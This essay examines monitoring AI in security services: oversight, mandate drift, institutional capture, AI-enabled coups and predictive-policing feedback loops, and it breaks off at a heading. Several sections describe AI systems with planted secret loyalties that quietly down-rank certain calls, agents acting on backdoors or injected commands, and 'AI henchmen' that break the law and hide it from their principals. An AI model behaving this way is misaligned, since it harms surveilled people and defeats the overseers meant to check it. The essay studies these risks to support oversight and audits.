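# Monitoring AI in state security services: conflicting loyalties, drift from the mandate and institutional capture

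## What a monitoring AI does in a security service and who oversees it

Security and intelligence services gather information about people who may threaten the state, mostly in secret, and hold far more of it than their staff can read. Many now use software to help process it. Monitoring AI is software that uses machine learning or language models to search, rank, flag or summarise information about people for a security service. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. A language model is a machine-learning system that reads and writes text, like the one behind ChatGPT.

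A monitoring AI takes direction from several sources. A statute limits what the service may collect and why. The government of the day sets priorities, the head of the agency decides how staff may use the tool, and the company that built the model has trained some behaviour into it. These usually agree. When they don't, the system may serve something other than its legal purpose, and anyone who can steer it may gain power over the service that relies on it. Whether that could happen, and how an outsider would notice, depends a good deal on where the service uses the software in its work.

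### One phone call, from interception to action

A security service needs legal authority to intercept and copy a phone call, commonly a warrant that names a person, a number or a class of communications. In the past, if the call was in a language that few of the service's analysts spoke, a linguist had to listen to the recording before anyone knew what was in it. *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (Horsley, 2024), by New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, collected what agencies had disclosed about their use of AI, along with press and academic reports. Britain's domestic service, MI5, uses machine-learning models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reportedly uses AI to identify who is speaking, and Canada's equivalent agency has had its own translation tool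 for more than 100 languages since late 2022.

So the service now stores a transcript with names, a time and two numbers attached, where it once stored a sound file. That change alone lets later searches find more. The stored data may also be used to train the next model. Horsley points out that this typically means repurposing the data, against the usual principle that a state collects personal data for a named, specific purpose.

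Weeks later an analyst runs a query, a search of already collected data for information about a person or subject, by typing one of the two numbers into a search tool. Rules often govern this step. The analyst may have to give a reason, and the system should record the search in the audit log, which shows who or what used the system, when, on which data and for what stated reason. AI is involved in the checking as well as the searching, since the NSA reportedly uses it to help apply legal and policy controls and to support its audit unit.

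If a query returns several thousand items, the analyst will read the first few dozen. The NSA has noted that AI can filter, flag and triage data of interest, and Horsley cites GCHQ, Britain's signals agency, on AI's potential to find unknown connections between targets. MI5 uses AI to help analysts assess whether someone who watches violent extremist videos might go on to commit a terrorist act. At the FBI, software reportedly checks summaries of calls to the public tip line for anything the call taker missed. In practice, nobody reads a call that the software ranks 3,000th, and the finished report will not mention it.

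The analyst then has to decide what the call means. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

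A report then goes to a minister, a military commander or the police, and somebody acts on it, perhaps by asking for a wider warrant or stopping a man at the border. Horsley warns that it might not be apparent when an AI system has informed an agency's action, and that responsibility can fall on the official nearest the decision, who had no influence over the algorithm. The action also produces new data. A wider warrant brings in more calls from the same circle of people, and the ranking software may then treat that circle as more important. In this feedback loop, the system's outputs determine what data it receives next, so early errors can persist or grow.

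Intelligence work traditionally moves from collection to analysis to dissemination, and each hand-over gives someone a chance to object. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, sets out a scheme in which these stages would run at the same time and adapt to one another. A service that worked this way would probably have fewer natural points at which to stop and check.

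### How far adoption has gone

In 2024 Australia's inspector-general, quoted by Horsley, described the country's agencies as "cautiously integrating" AI into their analysis. In mid-2026, by contrast, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said "We have to be aggressive" and that there is no risk-free approach to new technology. DiMolfetta reported his remarks in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026).

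In a speech on 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of the speech differ on human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report produced with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, describes a "fully autonomous" one. The longest account, Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), reports only that AI generated it. None of the three gives the report's subject, its readers or the checks it went through before release. It is therefore unclear whether a model ​condensed some foreign newspapers or weighed secret sources against each other.

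Ellis's plans for everyday work were more modest. The CIA will put AI "coworkers" in its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. They will draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and flag trends for a human to review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. But he expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

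Much of the pressure to adopt AI comes from above the agencies. By March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American services, was drafting a policy framework and standards to speed their adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption*. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum and became the main text on the subject. He directed the national security agencies to accelerate adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing so that the most advanced models from several suppliers reach staff quickly, and to start shared exchanges of data and models.

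In September, the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI would let analysts do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). That same month, the agency's director began to reorganise it around five mission centres, one of them for AI, according to unnamed sources (Matishak, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, 2026). Two of those sources said the agency's leaders knew that the speed of the change would "break things".

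### Who commands and who oversees

A chain of command runs from the head of government through a minister and the head of an agency to the analyst at the desk. The White House memorandum defines this chain as the designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. The word "individuals" excludes software and suppliers, and the word "lawful" excludes orders with an unlawful aim.

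In practice, chains of command are complicated. General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, also heads the military's Cyber Command and answers to both the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. He now coordinates the agencies that use AI and leads White House policy on it.

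An oversight body is a court, parliamentary committee, inspector or commission with legal power to examine a security service from outside its chain of command. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on applications for certain kinds of surveillance, and the intelligence committees of Congress question agency heads. In New Zealand, Horsley's office can examine what the agencies have done and is reviewing their AI. British ministers belong to the chain of command because they set a service's priorities, although some of their duties resemble oversight. They sign interception warrants, which a judicial commissioner must normally approve before the warrants take effect, and they answer to Parliament for the service.

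General laws on AI add little to this oversight. The European Union's AI Act exempts tools for military and national security purposes, as Horsley notes. In August 2024, New Zealand's intelligence agencies had not signed the country's algorithm charter, which commits other public bodies to using algorithms transparently.

The American memorandum forbids the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying that rule. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz both see value in keeping humans accountable. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says it is still unclear whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. He thinks Congress should decide. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity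 with Biden's policy than change, but argues that such a framework works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

### Mandate, principals and mixed loyalty

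A mandate is the set of purposes, targets and methods that law and formal authorisation allow a service or system. A service's mandate is usually set out in a statute, but a system's can be harder to find. In guidelines from 2020, which Horsley summarises, ODNI asked officials who buy or use an AI system to document its purpose, parameters and limitations. Inspectors can later compare the system's behaviour with such a document.

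Mandate drift is a lasting change in a system's behaviour that takes it outside its mandate without a lawful decision to change that mandate. A single improper search is a breach, but drift begins only when such searches become normal for the system. If a legislature widens the service's powers, the mandate has changed, so using the new powers is not drift, however objectionable they may be.

According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, a US Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 keeps the department's ban on improper large-scale monitoring with AI, but lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans on prohibited uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." But an identifiable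 official has to decide to grant a waiver, and a court or committee that learns of it can ask whether it was lawful. Bowman's other objection is closer to drift. The directive tells the department to share its models, and he expects one component to pick up a model that reviewers had examined for another component's mission, so a model's use could widen without anyone deciding that it should.

A principal, a term from the study of delegation, is a person or body on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, should act. In *AI and Expertise*, another article from the CIA's journal, Martin describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand their "senses and sense-making" to a service that can go where they cannot. The decision-maker is therefore the principal and the service is the agent. When an analyst passes part of the work to a language model, the service delegates a second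 time.

A system has mixed loyalty when it takes instructions from several principals whose demands can conflict. In a hypothetical domestic security service, an analyst's AI assistant is subject to a statute that requires a court order for any query about a citizen. The minister is worried about a march next month and wants to know which of its organisers have contacts abroad. The head of the agency has had engineers remove the field for entering a reason from "exploratory" searches only, because it slows people down. The supplier has trained the model to refuse to profile people for their political activity.

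The analyst now asks the assistant who is organising the march and whom they talk to overseas. The assistant can break the statute by running the search, or refuse and block what the minister wants. It can also treat the search as exploratory and log no reason for it. Nobody has tampered with the assistant, and in each case it would be following someone's instruction.

The four demands also reach the assistant by different routes. The supplier's limits are trained into the model, the agency head's are in the settings, and the minister's wish comes through the question the analyst types. The statute reaches it only if an engineer has turned it into a working rule, such as a block on searches that lack an order number. The White House memorandum requires systems to be steerable, meaning someone can shape their internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives, and controllable, meaning someone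 can monitor and correct them. Neither definition specifies whose objectives those are, which is roughly the issue in the contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

### Three directions of capture

An institution is captured when it serves a narrower interest than the one the law created it to serve. A monitoring AI could cause this in three ways.

The government in power could capture the service through the AI. If a president's office can change what the system looks for, it may be able to use the service against political opponents without first persuading many officials to help. The chain of command would still function normally, so resistance would have to come from an oversight body or from an official willing to defy their superiors.

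The service could also use the AI to escape government control. If only the service understands how its software ranks threats, it can choose which ones a minister hears about. It can also watch the people who are supposed to supervise it. In these cases the chain of command has failed, even though the minister may still receive reports on time.

Control could also pass to something outside both chains: a supplier, an intruder, or aims that the AI itself has learned. A supplier or an intruder might plant a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency in an AI system to advance one principal's interests while appearing to work normally. Learned aims would be different, because training can leave a model with a tendency that nobody chose. American agencies, including the NSA, made this distinction in October 2026 guidance for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's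 *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. If an agent acts on a backdoor, or on commands that an attacker has inserted into the text it reads, the guidance classes the action as instructed. An inspector who found a monitoring AI misbehaving would need to make the same distinction, because the remedy for a planted command is to find whoever planted it, and nobody planted a learned aim.

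No public case shows a supplier, an intruder or a model's own aims steering a monitoring AI inside a security service. The nearest event is an attack on an unclassified system that CIA and ODNI analysts use to examine publicly available information. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*, a second-hand account of reporting by the news site Nextgov, reports that the attackers may have used ARTEX, an autonomous hacking program. Officials reportedly said that the attack did not affect classified systems, and nobody has publicly established who the attackers were or what they took, if anything. The account gives no sign that they altered any AI's output to the analysts. Security services keep such incidents secret, so the absence of a public case is weaker evidence than it would be in banking or medicine.

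## Why control of a monitoring AI could give control of a security service

A minister who relies on a security service cannot redo its work, because the service holds the intercepts and employs the people who can translate them, while the minister gets only a report. If the service also wants something that the minister doesn't, such as a larger budget or less attention to its own mistakes, it can use what it knows to get its way. Political scientists call this the principal-agent problem, with the minister as the principal and the service as the agent. It arises only when the agent has both private knowledge and different aims. If the service shared the minister's aims, its knowledge would simply be useful, and if it had no private knowledge, the minister could easily catch it pursuing aims of its own.

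The problem comes up again when the service passes work to a language model, because an analyst can't reread several thousand items to check the model's summary. AI researchers call a system intent-aligned if it reliably does what its principal intended. Developers do not yet know how to build one, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. If they learned how, such a system would solve the problem for the head of the agency by providing a workforce with no aims of its own. But the minister, the courts and the public also have a claim on the service, and they could be worse off because fewer people would be able to stop an improper order from being carried out.

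### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers have an older version of this problem with soldiers. It is known as the guardianship dilemma: a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove her. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015). Using a formal model, McMahon and Slantchev found a gap in the usual argument that a ruler who faces a dangerous enemy has to build a strong army and accept a higher risk of a coup.

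In the model, a ruler gives a general some forces, and he either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever comes out on top then has to face the enemy. Call the general's effective strength s, which is his resources multiplied by his competence. He beats the ruler's own defences, which count as 1, with probability s/(s + 1), and beats an enemy of strength T with probability s/(s + T). If he stays loyal and beats the enemy, he keeps the benefits he already enjoys, b. If he takes over and beats the enemy, he gets 1. A coup costs him c whether it works or not. So he rebels when

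s/(s + T) × (s/(s + 1) − b) > c.

With b = 0.5, c = 0.1 and s = 4, the left side is 0.24 against a weak enemy (T = 1), and the general rebels. Against a strong enemy (T = 12), it drops to 0.075, and he stays loyal because he would probably lose his prize to the enemy anyway.

A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore arm her general to match it. She gets into trouble when he knows more about the threat than she does. If she arms him for an enemy of size 12 and the enemy turns out to be size 1, he is strong enough to overthrow her and has little else to fear. If she arms him for an enemy of size 1 and it turns out to be size 12, he stays loyal and probably loses the war.

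McMahon and Slantchev's model is about armies, and a security service can't usually take power by force. But the service supplies much of the ruler's estimate of the threat, T. Anyone who can adjust how its AI ranks threats can make one look bigger, and so win more money and powers. The AI could also make a minister safer. If she had her own access to the software, and staff who understood it, she would know more than ministers used to, which should reduce her risk by McMahon and Slantchev's reasoning.

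The general in the model also differs from software in why he is loyal. He is loyal when it benefits him, not by character, so the ruler can keep him loyal by choosing someone from a privileged group. An AI has no such stake in the regime, and its loyalty depends on the people who train and configure it.

### Why rulers need other people

The head of the hypothetical domestic service might want to know about the march organisers' debts and affairs. Without AI, she would need a technician to set up the intercepts, linguists to listen, analysts to write up the results and probably a lawyer willing to overlook it. Any of them could refuse, tell a journalist or work slowly until the march was over.

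The more people who have to know, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse or tell someone outside. If each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 98 per cent with 200 people and about 10 per cent with five. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they don't. One resignation can encourage others, and fear can keep a whole office silent.

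Officials may refuse an unlawful order because of their conscience or because of the law. An American official who wilfully deprives someone of their constitutional rights commits a crime. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, regard a diverse and "imperfectly loyal" human workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny. They worry about replacing it with what they call AI henchmen, systems that obey the law only to keep their principal out of trouble. Such a system would break the law if it expected nobody to find out, and it might hide the crime from its principal so that the principal could honestly deny knowing about it.

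They illustrate the loss with a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine as punishment. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if an AI running the prison did the same in an American state with strong legal immunity. Someone wrongly watched by a monitoring AI would be even worse off, because they might never find out.

Staff refusal is an unreliable check. The intelligence services of Peru and South Korea interfered in politics even though they relied on human staff. The law can also leave people unsure whether they may refuse. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion when even a senior American commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order that might violate civil liberties. A junior analyst would probably find refusing harder.

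### Three ways AI could remove that limit

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could free a leader from this dependence. The report, from the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about the seizure of whole states, often with military robots, but each of its three risk factors has a counterpart in a security service.

An AI workforce could be loyal only to the leaders of its institution. According to the paper, this is unlikely by default, because there will be pressure to make government systems obey the law. In one of the paper's scenarios, engineers train a military system to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, and in some circumstances it carries out illegal orders. The equivalent in a security service might be an assistant that accepts the director's word that a search is authorised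 instead of requiring a court order number. Such a setting would be easy to defend because leaders have a legitimate claim to obedience, and fewer people would question it in a crisis.

Forethought adds that governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. With cheap AI labour, a service could read everything its existing warrants cover, starting with the government's opponents. Each search might be legal, so an inspector who looked only for unauthorised searches would miss the focus on opponents.

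An AI could also have a secret loyalty. A monitoring system with one could translate and rank nearly every item correctly, while ranking the calls of one politician's associates just low enough that nobody read them. "AI-Enabled Coups", a paper published in April 2025, argues that an AI company's executives are the most likely source of a secret loyalty, though an official or a foreign state could also be behind it. The paper says it would be very difficult at that time to plant one in a prominent system without anyone noticing. This would probably become easier as AI took over AI research, because few humans would then watch the work and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty to the next. Researchers have begun to test whether auditors can find such loyalties.

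The third risk factor, exclusive access to powerful AI, does not depend on the AI being disloyal. If a director's office had the only tool able to link everything in the service's archive, it could learn more about ministers than they could learn about the service. An oversight body without a comparable tool would have to rely on the service's own summaries. In one Forethought scenario, most officers take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few plotters with exclusive hacking tools break into it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. An AI assistant used by every analyst would carry a similar risk, because whoever altered it could change many assessments without persuading any of the analysts.

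All three factors, according to the paper, depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, able to outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Capturing a security service is a smaller undertaking than seizing a state and might require less capable AI. Once software reads, translates and ranks material well enough for a service to stop employing people to do it, fewer people are left who could refuse orders.

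### When nobody is trying to seize power

The discussion so far has assumed a person who wants control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a state's dependence on its people could also weaken without anyone plotting it. States look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws without force. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. AI could have a similar effect, the paper argues, if it did most of the work and produced most of the revenue.

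Security forces also limit how a government can treat its people. If it mistreats the forces, or the population they come from, too badly, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can refuse particular orders too. AI could weaken both limits, and better surveillance could let a state stop protests before they build up pressure. A domestic security service relies on the public for witness reports, informants and recruits. If it got most of its warnings from intercepted data, it might lose less by alienating the public.

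Governments can have ordinary motives for adopting AI, such as keeping up with rival states and saving money. Software, if they can control it, also doesn't take bribes or build its own power base. Each system may meet its specification while the institution as a whole serves the public less and less, so an inspector who examined the systems one at a time could pass all of them.

### Staff, rival agencies and audits

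Security services will probably need people for a long time, which weakens the argument in the short run. People still meet informants and sign warrant applications. Automation even adds people who can refuse, such as an engineer whom the director asks to remove the field where users enter a reason. But people can refuse only what they know about, and analysts don't see what the AI has ranked low, so a service could keep all its analysts and still lose part of the check they provide. A leader also doesn't need to replace everyone. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

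Most large states have several security agencies, and if these used different AI systems, they might catch one another's errors. McMahon and Slantchev cite a 2012 study by Powell that provides some evidence for the general idea. Powell found that parallel forces and similar precautions made coups rarer and less likely to succeed. But he counted an extensive domestic surveillance apparatus among those precautions, and his result is about the safety of rulers, which a surveillance service can protect at the public's expense.

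Buying from several suppliers, as the White House memorandum requires, would give some protection against a disloyal supplier or an intruder, but only if the products were independent. Two companies that built their tools on the same underlying model could pass on the same hidden flaw. Using several suppliers would give much less protection against a president, because all the agencies obey the president.

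Software has an advantage over human analysts because an inspector can copy and test it. The inspector can give a stored model the same file again with the names changed and compare the rankings, whereas nobody can rerun an analyst's past judgement. Forethought recommends that AI developers log and review how people use their systems, and open their training data and code to auditors. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which is a short code computed from the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that changes if anyone alters them.

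These records have limits. A matching fingerprint proves that the model hasn't changed since someone took the fingerprint, but the model may already have had a secret loyalty by then. Misuse may also be impossible to spot in any single session, because each request looks like normal work. The officials who run the software can also withhold the logs or let some searches go unrecorded.

### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

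If designers can make an AI obedient to one leader, they may also be able to make one that obeys its leaders only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only "law-following" AI agents, which refuse illegal orders and also refuse to carry out legal orders by illegal means. In a security service, such an AI might refuse illegal orders more reliably than staff because a director can't threaten it with a transfer. An analyst who fears for their job may run the search that the director demands.

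The case for building in such limits is strongest in government, because punishment after the fact works badly there. The workshop proceedings attribute this to official immunity, the prospect of pardons and the state's greater resources in court, among other reasons. Few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

Earlier proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code, whereas current language models can read the statute itself. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and the company's later o3 earned several A+ grades. Those grades are evidence of legal knowledge, but they don't show whether a system would act on that knowledge under pressure from a director.

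A law-following AI would also need a way to interpret the law. Suppose the hypothetical service's statute requires a court order for any query about a citizen, and an analyst searches for a phone number whose owner is unknown. An AI that followed the statute's wording (a textualist approach) might run the search because no citizen has been identified, while one that followed its purpose (a purposivist approach) might ask for an order first. The AI's designers would have to choose between these approaches or combine them.

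The workshop also discussed having the AI predict what a court would decide. That would be difficult in surveillance law, where many rulings are secret. If the agency's own lawyers supplied the interpretation instead, whoever appointed them would have a good deal of control over the AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* raises a harder case, a constitutional crisis in which different authorities disagree about what is legal. It also warns that leaders could use AI to write legal justifications persuasive enough to win over the system that is supposed to refuse.

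O'Keefe and colleagues propose making the AI a legal actor with duties but not the full rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers this the proposal's central innovation and looks for precedents in existing law. Some workshop participants feared that giving AI this status would draw attention away from the companies that build the systems. In a security service, it might also let a director blame the AI for an unlawful search.

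A law-following AI would probably be most useful where the law is clear, as with a flat ban on searching without an order. A government that wanted to misuse its security service could start where the law is vague, or use its majority to change the law.

### Possible and likely

The theory shows how control of a monitoring AI could lead to control of a service, but not how often anyone would use it that way. It also identifies facts that an oversight body could check, such as how many people must know about an improper search before it can happen. Forethought calls the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high", but that is a judgement rather than a probability calculated from the three risk factors.

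In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* are unlikely to unfold as written. He argues that their feedback loops only make matters worse and that they leave out the people who would organise, resist and change course. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. This is a good objection to predictions about whole societies, but it is weaker for a secret service, because the public can't resist something it doesn't know about. Jedlička's historical analogies, which he describes as mainly heuristic, also don't provide a probability.

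The guardianship dilemma is a reason for caution about arguments of this kind. Its logic seemed sound for centuries, but when McMahon and Slantchev took account of the fact that a rebel general still has to fight the enemy, its prediction reversed for a ruler who knows the size of the threat. The argument about monitoring AI is only a few years old and may have left out something just as important. The records of real services are more likely than further theory to reveal any such omission.

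## How a monitoring system moves away from its mandate

A monitoring AI can drift from its mandate even when no one is trying to capture it. Staff find new uses for its data, engineers adjust its settings, and its results influence which data it receives next. Someone with access can also redirect it deliberately and disguise the change as maintenance.

Security services publish very little about how their systems change, so most of the evidence comes from fraud detection and software that police use to choose where to patrol. In both fields, as in a security service, an organisation mainly learns about the people it chooses to examine. The mathematics should therefore apply to security services too, though the speed and size of the changes measured in one city probably won't.

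### New purposes for old data

Suppose a domestic security service collects phone and travel records under a statute that lets it use them only to investigate espionage. The police ask it to check one number in a kidnapping, and a lawyer approves an exception. Similar requests follow, some about drugs, and an engineer adds a "serious crime" option to the search menu to save time. A year later the service retrains its ranking model on every search that analysts marked as useful, including the drug searches. The model now ranks people for two purposes, although the document that describes it still lists only espionage and the lawyer considered only the kidnapping request.

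Legal scholars call a monitoring system's move away from its mandate "function creep". *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity. The change looks like a series of small additions, but the system ends up doing a different kind of thing.

Function creep becomes mandate drift only if the new use falls outside what the law allows, which can be hard to show for a security service. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, points out that broad police and intelligence mandates let agencies override purpose limits in the name of national security, so wider surveillance may still be within the rules. It cites a proposal by the law scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou to build the purpose limit into the software when it is designed. In the hypothetical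 service, a drug search would then fail until somebody changed the code, and an inspector could ask who changed it and on what authority.

### A stand-in for the legal target

Machine-learning software needs examples labelled with the right answers. A service may have a legal mandate to find espionage, but a country might convict only a handful of spies in a decade, far too few to train on. The service does have thousands of old case files, so its developers train the model to recognise cases that analysts opened. They use these cases as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for espionage.

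A model trained on analysts' case files learns whom analysts tend to suspect. If two groups of 10,000 people contain the same number of spies, but analysts opened 200 cases in one group and 50 in the other, the model will on average score members of the first group about four times as high. The usual accuracy test wouldn't expose the problem, because the developers would test the model against other case files from the same analysts. If the model cleared a spy whom nobody had investigated, the test would count that as a correct answer.

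Amsterdam built a system of this kind to screen welfare applications. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city designed its model to replicate the first screening by staff, who check applications for mistakes and pass worrying ones to an investigator. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes a tool for deciding whether an application is "research-worthy", and lists it as out of use since September 2023. That label was reasonable for deciding where an investigator should look first, but it would have been a poor measure of fraud, because an honest application can also be worth investigating.

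The gap is probably wider for spies because they are so rare. Their rarity also means that most alarms will be false when a service screens its own staff.

### How attention produces its own evidence

PredPol, an American company, sold police forces a program that predicted where crime would happen. Its developers borrowed the method from seismology. Each area has a background rate of crime, and each recorded incident raises the predicted rate nearby for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the objection that seismographs stand everywhere and detect earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas police discover many crimes only where they patrol.

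Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the consequences with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a past record, red for group A and black for group B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, searches the group it represents, and puts the ball back. If the search finds an incident, they add another ball of the same colour. They add no ball for the other group, because nobody searched it.

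Let a and b be the numbers of records for the two groups, and p and q the chances that a look at each group finds something. The next new record then belongs to group A with probability

a × p / (a × p + b × q).

Suppose the groups are equal in size and behave alike, so that p = q, but the archive already holds 60 records for A and 40 for B. The rates cancel, and the next record belongs to A with a probability of 60 per cent. After 100 more records, the archive will on average hold 120 for A and 80 for B. The split is still 60 to 40, so the system has not corrected its error. An analyst may trust the figure more, because it is now based on twice as many records.

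Individual runs of this process differ from the average. Ensign and colleagues cite a theorem by Renlund under which A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions. The distribution's shape depends only on the starting records. If A starts with 60 of the archive's 100 records, its share ends between 50 and 70 per cent in about 95 per cent of runs. If A starts with six of ten, the range is 30 to 86 per cent. Chance findings in a system's first months can therefore have a lasting effect.

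The skew grows much faster if all attention goes to the group with more records. After 100 further findings, the archive holds 160 records on A and 40 on B, so A's share is 80 per cent. After 1,000, it holds 1,060 on A and still 40 on B, and A's share is 96 per cent. The two groups still behave alike, but nobody has looked at B again. A service comes close to this rule when its analysts read only the top of a ranked list.

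Under the proportional rule, a small real difference in rates also changes the result. If a look at A finds something 11 per cent of the time and a look at B 10 per cent, A should get 11/21 of the attention, or 52.4 per cent. But if the archive starts with 60 records for A and 40 for B, A's share rises to an average of 61.6 per cent after 100 more findings, and to 65 per cent when the archive holds about 970 records. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share eventually reaches 100 per cent, however small the difference in rates.

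"Eventually" can mean a very long time, since by the same arithmetic the average share reaches 80 per cent only after more than three million records. If B had the higher rate instead, its share would pass 50 per cent after about 6,900 records and keep rising past the correct figure. In a real service, a proportional rule would probably do more harm by preserving an old error than by causing runaway growth in one share.

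Deleting old records speeds up the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates for two Oakland neighbourhoods, one of which deserved 56.7 per cent of the patrols, and gave each record a 1 per cent chance of being deleted each day. Over 1,000 days the urn converged on sending every patrol to that neighbourhood. They report similar results without the deletions. But deletion keeps the archive small, so each new finding counts for more, and a service that deletes old records to protect privacy could strengthen its feedback loop by accident.

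Reports from outside the loop weaken it. In the example with rates of 11 and 10 per cent, A's share would settle at 53.6 per cent, close to the correct 52.4, if the public reported incidents at the true rates and their reports counted as much as the service's own findings. Burglary victims often call the police, but victims of espionage seldom notice it, so a counter-espionage service gets fewer such reports.

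A skewed archive breaches the mandate only under some conditions, for example if the law requires a reason to suspect each person but the ranking increasingly reflects how often the service has looked at people like them.

### Tests in Oakland and Baltimore

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, gave an early demonstration with real police data. To estimate drug crime in Oakland without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. The survey implied that drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records from 2010 showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

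They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. In a second run, they assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the program sent them, and fed those extra crimes back in. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other areas widened over the year.

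Both runs were simulations. Oakland's police had turned down predictive policing, according to Motherboard. Critics questioned whether a survey of where drug users live can show where drug crimes happen. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It added that the feedback result does not depend on the survey, because extra findings in targeted places would skew even a representative set of records. That answer is convincing about the feedback loop, but the claim that Oakland's records were skewed to begin with still depends on the survey.

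A field trial in Los Angeles provides contrary evidence. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did, and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests. Two of the three had helped develop the PredPol algorithm. The trial did not test long-run feedback, and its comparison would not reveal a bias that the analysts and the algorithm shared.

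The fullest recent test is *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026). It simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore with PredPol's method and with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recent crime was densest. PredPol's method was more accurate and fairer on average, but its bias grew faster. In the preprint, Semsar and colleagues report that the spread of officers across neighbourhoods under PredPol's method became more unequal in all eight scenarios. Feedback affected both methods, so a service that went back from AI to simple counts would still have a feedback loop.

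### Correcting for the system's own attention

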